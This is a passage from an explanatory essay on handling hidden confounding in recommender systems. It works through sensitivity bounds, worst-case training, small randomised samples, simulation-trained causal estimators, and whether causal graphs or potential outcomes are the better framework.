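Suppose that 200 of a service's 1,000 users rated a film, and 120 of them liked it. Nothing in the log helps predict who rates the film, so p is 20% for everyone and each rating has a weight of 5. The estimate is that 60% of all users would like the film. But people who expect to enjoy a film are more likely to watch it. With Γ = 2, a user's true probability of rating the film could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so the weight could be from 9 to 3.

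The estimate is lowest if everyone who would like the film had a 33% chance of rating it. The 120 who liked it then represent 360 users, and the other 640 would not like it. The estimate is highest if everyone who would dislike the film had a 33% chance of rating it. The 80 who disliked it then represent 240 users, and the other 760 would like it. In both cases, the other group's probability of rating the film also stays within its limits. The true share of users who would like the film is therefore between 36% and 76%.

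An analyst cannot learn Γ from the log, so has to judge which values are plausible. Working backwards from a decision often helps. If an experiment has shown that 50% of users like a rival film, the first film is certain to be the better choice only while Γ is below about 1.3. The analyst can then ask whether hidden factors are likely to change the odds of rating a film by more than about 30%. That seems quite likely, because people choose which films to watch.

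### Training for the worst case

A recommender can also use these limits in training. Li describes an earlier method, the Robust Deconfounder, that repeatedly picks whichever weights within the limits make the model's total error largest, then changes the model to reduce that error. The aim is a model that works reasonably well whatever the hidden confounders are.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding*, found a flaw in this procedure. Errors are never negative, so the largest total always comes from setting every weight to its upper limit. In the film example, each of the 200 ratings would then count for 9 users, or 1,800 in total, but the service has only 1,000 users, so no set of true propensities could produce these weights.

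Their own method estimates how much an ad changes each user's behaviour. It uses a penalty to keep the average weight close to the average of the original weights. The printed formula adds this penalty but should subtract it, because that step is a maximisation.

The researchers tested the new method on two public datasets in which they had hidden some confounders, and on company data in which outside platforms had influenced who saw the ads. The method improved on ordinary inverse propensity weighting by up to 5.4% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks users by an ad's effect, but most gains were smaller, such as 1.8% and 2.8% for two models on the Criteo advertising data. The Robust Deconfounder did no better overall than ordinary weighting.

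Zhang and colleagues also prove that a service does not need these methods if it has overlap and records its own propensities. Sensitivity analysis is for everyone else, including services whose users choose for themselves and researchers who use old datasets.

PUID, Li's own method, gives each user-item pair its own Γ. Li argues that hidden confounding is probably weaker for users with complete profiles, so a single Γ will be too strict for some users and too lenient for others. The method sets Γ according to how much the recorded features help predict whether the user rated the item.

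Li argues that hidden confounders matter less when recorded features predict exposure well, but the printed formula makes Γ larger in that case. If the features don't help predict exposure at all, the formula gives a Γ of zero, although Γ cannot be less than 1.

Li tested PUID on randomly shown items from the coat data, the Yahoo! songs and the video dataset KuaiRec. One measure was the probability of ranking an item the user liked above one the user disliked. With doubly robust training, PUID scored 68.4% on the coat data, 61.8% on Yahoo! and 76.8% on KuaiRec, compared with 68.3%, 60.9% and 76.4% for the Robust Deconfounder. On KuaiRec, ordinary doubly robust training beat PUID on a second measure, which concentrates on the top of the list. These small and mixed gains are weak evidence for giving each pairing its own Γ, especially as the formula does not match the argument for it.

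### Adding a small randomised sample

A small experiment can supply some of the information that analysts have to assume in a sensitivity analysis. Suppose the service asks 50 randomly chosen users to watch the film from the earlier example, and 20 of them like it, which gives an estimate of 40% instead of 60%. With so few users, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the experiment alone is not very precise.

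Combining the 40% estimate with the log shows how often users rate a film they would like and one they would not. If the estimate is right, 400 of the 1,000 users would like the film, and 120 of them (30%) rated it. Of the 600 who would not like it, 80 (about 13%) rated it. The service can use these two rates as propensities for films it has not tested.

Suppose another film has 75 ratings from users who liked it and 100 from users who did not. The raw share is 43%. Dividing 75 by 30% gives 250 users who would like the film, and dividing 100 by 13.3% gives 750 who would not, so the corrected share is 25%. The calculation assumes that people decide whether to rate the two films in the same way. The corrected share would be wrong if, say, critics had told everyone to see the second film. The experiment also gives some idea of Γ, which would have to be at least 1.7 to allow for a 30% chance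 of rating the film when the estimate was 20%.

Li describes several methods that use a randomised sample in more elaborate ways. One adjusts the weights on the logged rows until a model trained on them does well on the random sample, and AutoDebias adjusts other settings of the correction in the same way. KDRec trains one model on the random sample, then uses its predictions to help train a second model on the log. Li objects that the first model is unreliable because services collect little random data, and that no theory explains how its predictions would remove the bias from the second model.

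Because random recommendations make the service worse, companies also limit them. PUID doesn't need them for training, and Li uses them only to test the result. But without them, no one can confirm from the log that Γ is large enough. Even a few hundred random recommendations could therefore be more useful than a better way of guessing Γ.

### Training an estimator on simulated causal models

The newest approach trains a neural network on simulated data to estimate effects. Researchers write a program that generates many structural causal models with different graphs or equations. For each model, the program produces a dataset and calculates the true effect from the model's equations. The network trains on these examples until it can estimate the effect from a dataset alone. It can then estimate effects from real data without further training.

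Do-PFN and CausalPFN, both from 2025, are general-purpose estimators of this kind. Do-PFN was trained on simulations with many different causal graphs. CausalPFN was trained only on simulations with no unmeasured confounding, so it automates adjustment for recorded variables but does not account for unmeasured confounders.

The collection of simulated models acts as a prior, because it sets how common each kind of causal model is before anyone looks at the data. If the camera shop's log leaves out interest in photography, it fits three models, with effects of 28, 10 and 0 percentage points. If the simulations contained only these three models in equal numbers, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error would be the average of the three effects, about 13 points. If most of the simulations had no hidden confounders, the estimate would be closer to 28. More data from the shop would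 not change either estimate.

Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, use this approach to test whether a question has a useful answer. Let Θ be the true effect in a simulated model and φ the estimate from the data. For a given prior and a given family of estimators, they call the effect identifiable if some estimator in the family satisfies

P(|Θ − φ| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, if ε is 2 percentage points and δ is 5%, the estimate must be within 2 points of the truth in at least 95% of simulated cases. The usual definition of identification is stricter in that all models that fit the data must imply the same effect, but it assumes unlimited data.

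This definition can help with questions that graphs leave open. In one experiment, a graph allowed three valid ways to adjust for the recorded variables but did not determine which would give the most precise estimate. For simulated models with yes-or-no variables, adjusting for two variables worked best. When Bynum and colleagues used random neural networks as the equations instead, adjusting for nothing worked best. The best choice depended on the prior, even though the graph was the same.

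Another study combined logged and experimental data from a system with a hidden confounder. Adding some experimental data to the logged data made the estimates much better, especially when the confounding was strong. But estimates from experimental data alone were worse than estimates from logged data alone. The experimental data came from setting the treatment to values between −1 and 1, while the study was estimating the effect of raising the treatment by one from its natural value. A service that adds a randomised sample to its log could have the same problem if the sample doesn't cover the changes being considered.

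The results for single cases agree with the theory. The network could estimate the average effect for users with given features. It could estimate the effect on one particular user only if the data included that user's outcome both with and without the treatment, which is possible in a simulation but not in a log of real users.

The method also has weaknesses that ordinary identification does not. In some cases, the estimates of single-user effects became substantially worse when the dataset grew. In one test with 100 observations, one type of network explained 89% of the variation in these effects and another explained only 47%, although both had the same information. The search may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong network. If it succeeds, it shows that the question has an answer within the simulated world, but someone still has to argue that the real system resembles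 that world. This is hard to argue for a recommender with thousands of items, since these experiments used only a handful of variables.

### Whether these methods avoid graphs

Zhu and colleagues prefer substitute confounders because they consider causal graphs subjective. People who favour Pearl's approach would answer that the method still makes causal assumptions, which a graph would make easier to see. In *Multiple Causes* (2019), Wang and Blei themselves later described the deconfounder using a graph in which some causes act as proxies for others. On a film service, for example, watching other westerns can stand in for the taste that confounds the effect of a particular western.

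A graph of the deconfounded recommender would have an arrow from the user's taste to every exposure, and no arrows between exposures. Anyone who knows how the service works could object that the graph needs an arrow from the first film in a series to the second. The same assumption can be stated as independence of the exposures given a latent factor, but the mistake is harder to notice in that form. Wang, Richardson and Robins report a similar argument from Pearl, that assumptions about potential outcomes can be hard to interpret without a description of the process behind them. They add that researchers sometimes make such assumptions without justifying them.

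Supporters of the potential-outcomes approach answer that most questions need only a few assumptions. To estimate the average effect of the camera recommendation, an analyst needs to assume that, among equally interested users, whether a user sees it is unrelated to what that user would do with or without it. The analyst does not have to explain where the interest came from or what else affects purchases. The approach is especially attractive when an experiment or a chance event justifies the assumption, because a diagram of the whole system would add claims that the estimate does not need.

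Wang, Richardson and Robins quantify the difference using a model with three yes-or-no variables, like the camera shop's. A full description of the potential outcomes has seven yes-or-no parts. One is the user's interest, two are what the shop would do at each level of interest, and four are what the user would do under each combination of interest and recommendation. These parts can combine in 128 ways, so specifying their probabilities takes 127 numbers.

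The assumption of no unmeasured confounding imposes four constraints and leaves 123 free numbers. A structural causal model with independent background variables leaves 19, so it imposes 104 further constraints that are not needed to estimate the average effect. For example, whether the shop would recommend the camera to a user if she were interested must be independent of whether she would buy it if she were uninterested. No experiment can check this, because she cannot be interested and uninterested at the same time.

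That is a strong objection to using a full structural model when an average is enough, but a weaker one to using graphs, because the 104 constraints come from the equations and the independent background variables. A causal graph used only to predict the effects of interventions does not impose those constraints. Wang, Richardson and Robins recommend defining the effect with potential outcomes, then using a graph to judge whether the assumptions are believable. They also describe a kind of graph that includes potential outcomes. It splits the treatment into two nodes, one for what the person would naturally have received and one for what the intervention sets, and labels everything the second node affects as a potential outcome.

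Graphs are less useful for sensitivity analysis. A graph can show that a hidden factor affects both exposure and rating, but not whether the factor could double the odds of exposure or only raise them by a tenth. The potential-outcomes approach is better here because a single number for the factor's strength, which readers can dispute, is easier to assess than a diagram that omits it.

Estimators trained on simulations depend most on graphs, because every training example comes from a complete structural model. The user does not have to draw a graph, but the researchers who wrote the simulation have already chosen which graphs and equations it generates, and how often. Unless they describe those choices clearly, the user has to read the simulation code to find out which assumptions the estimate depends on.
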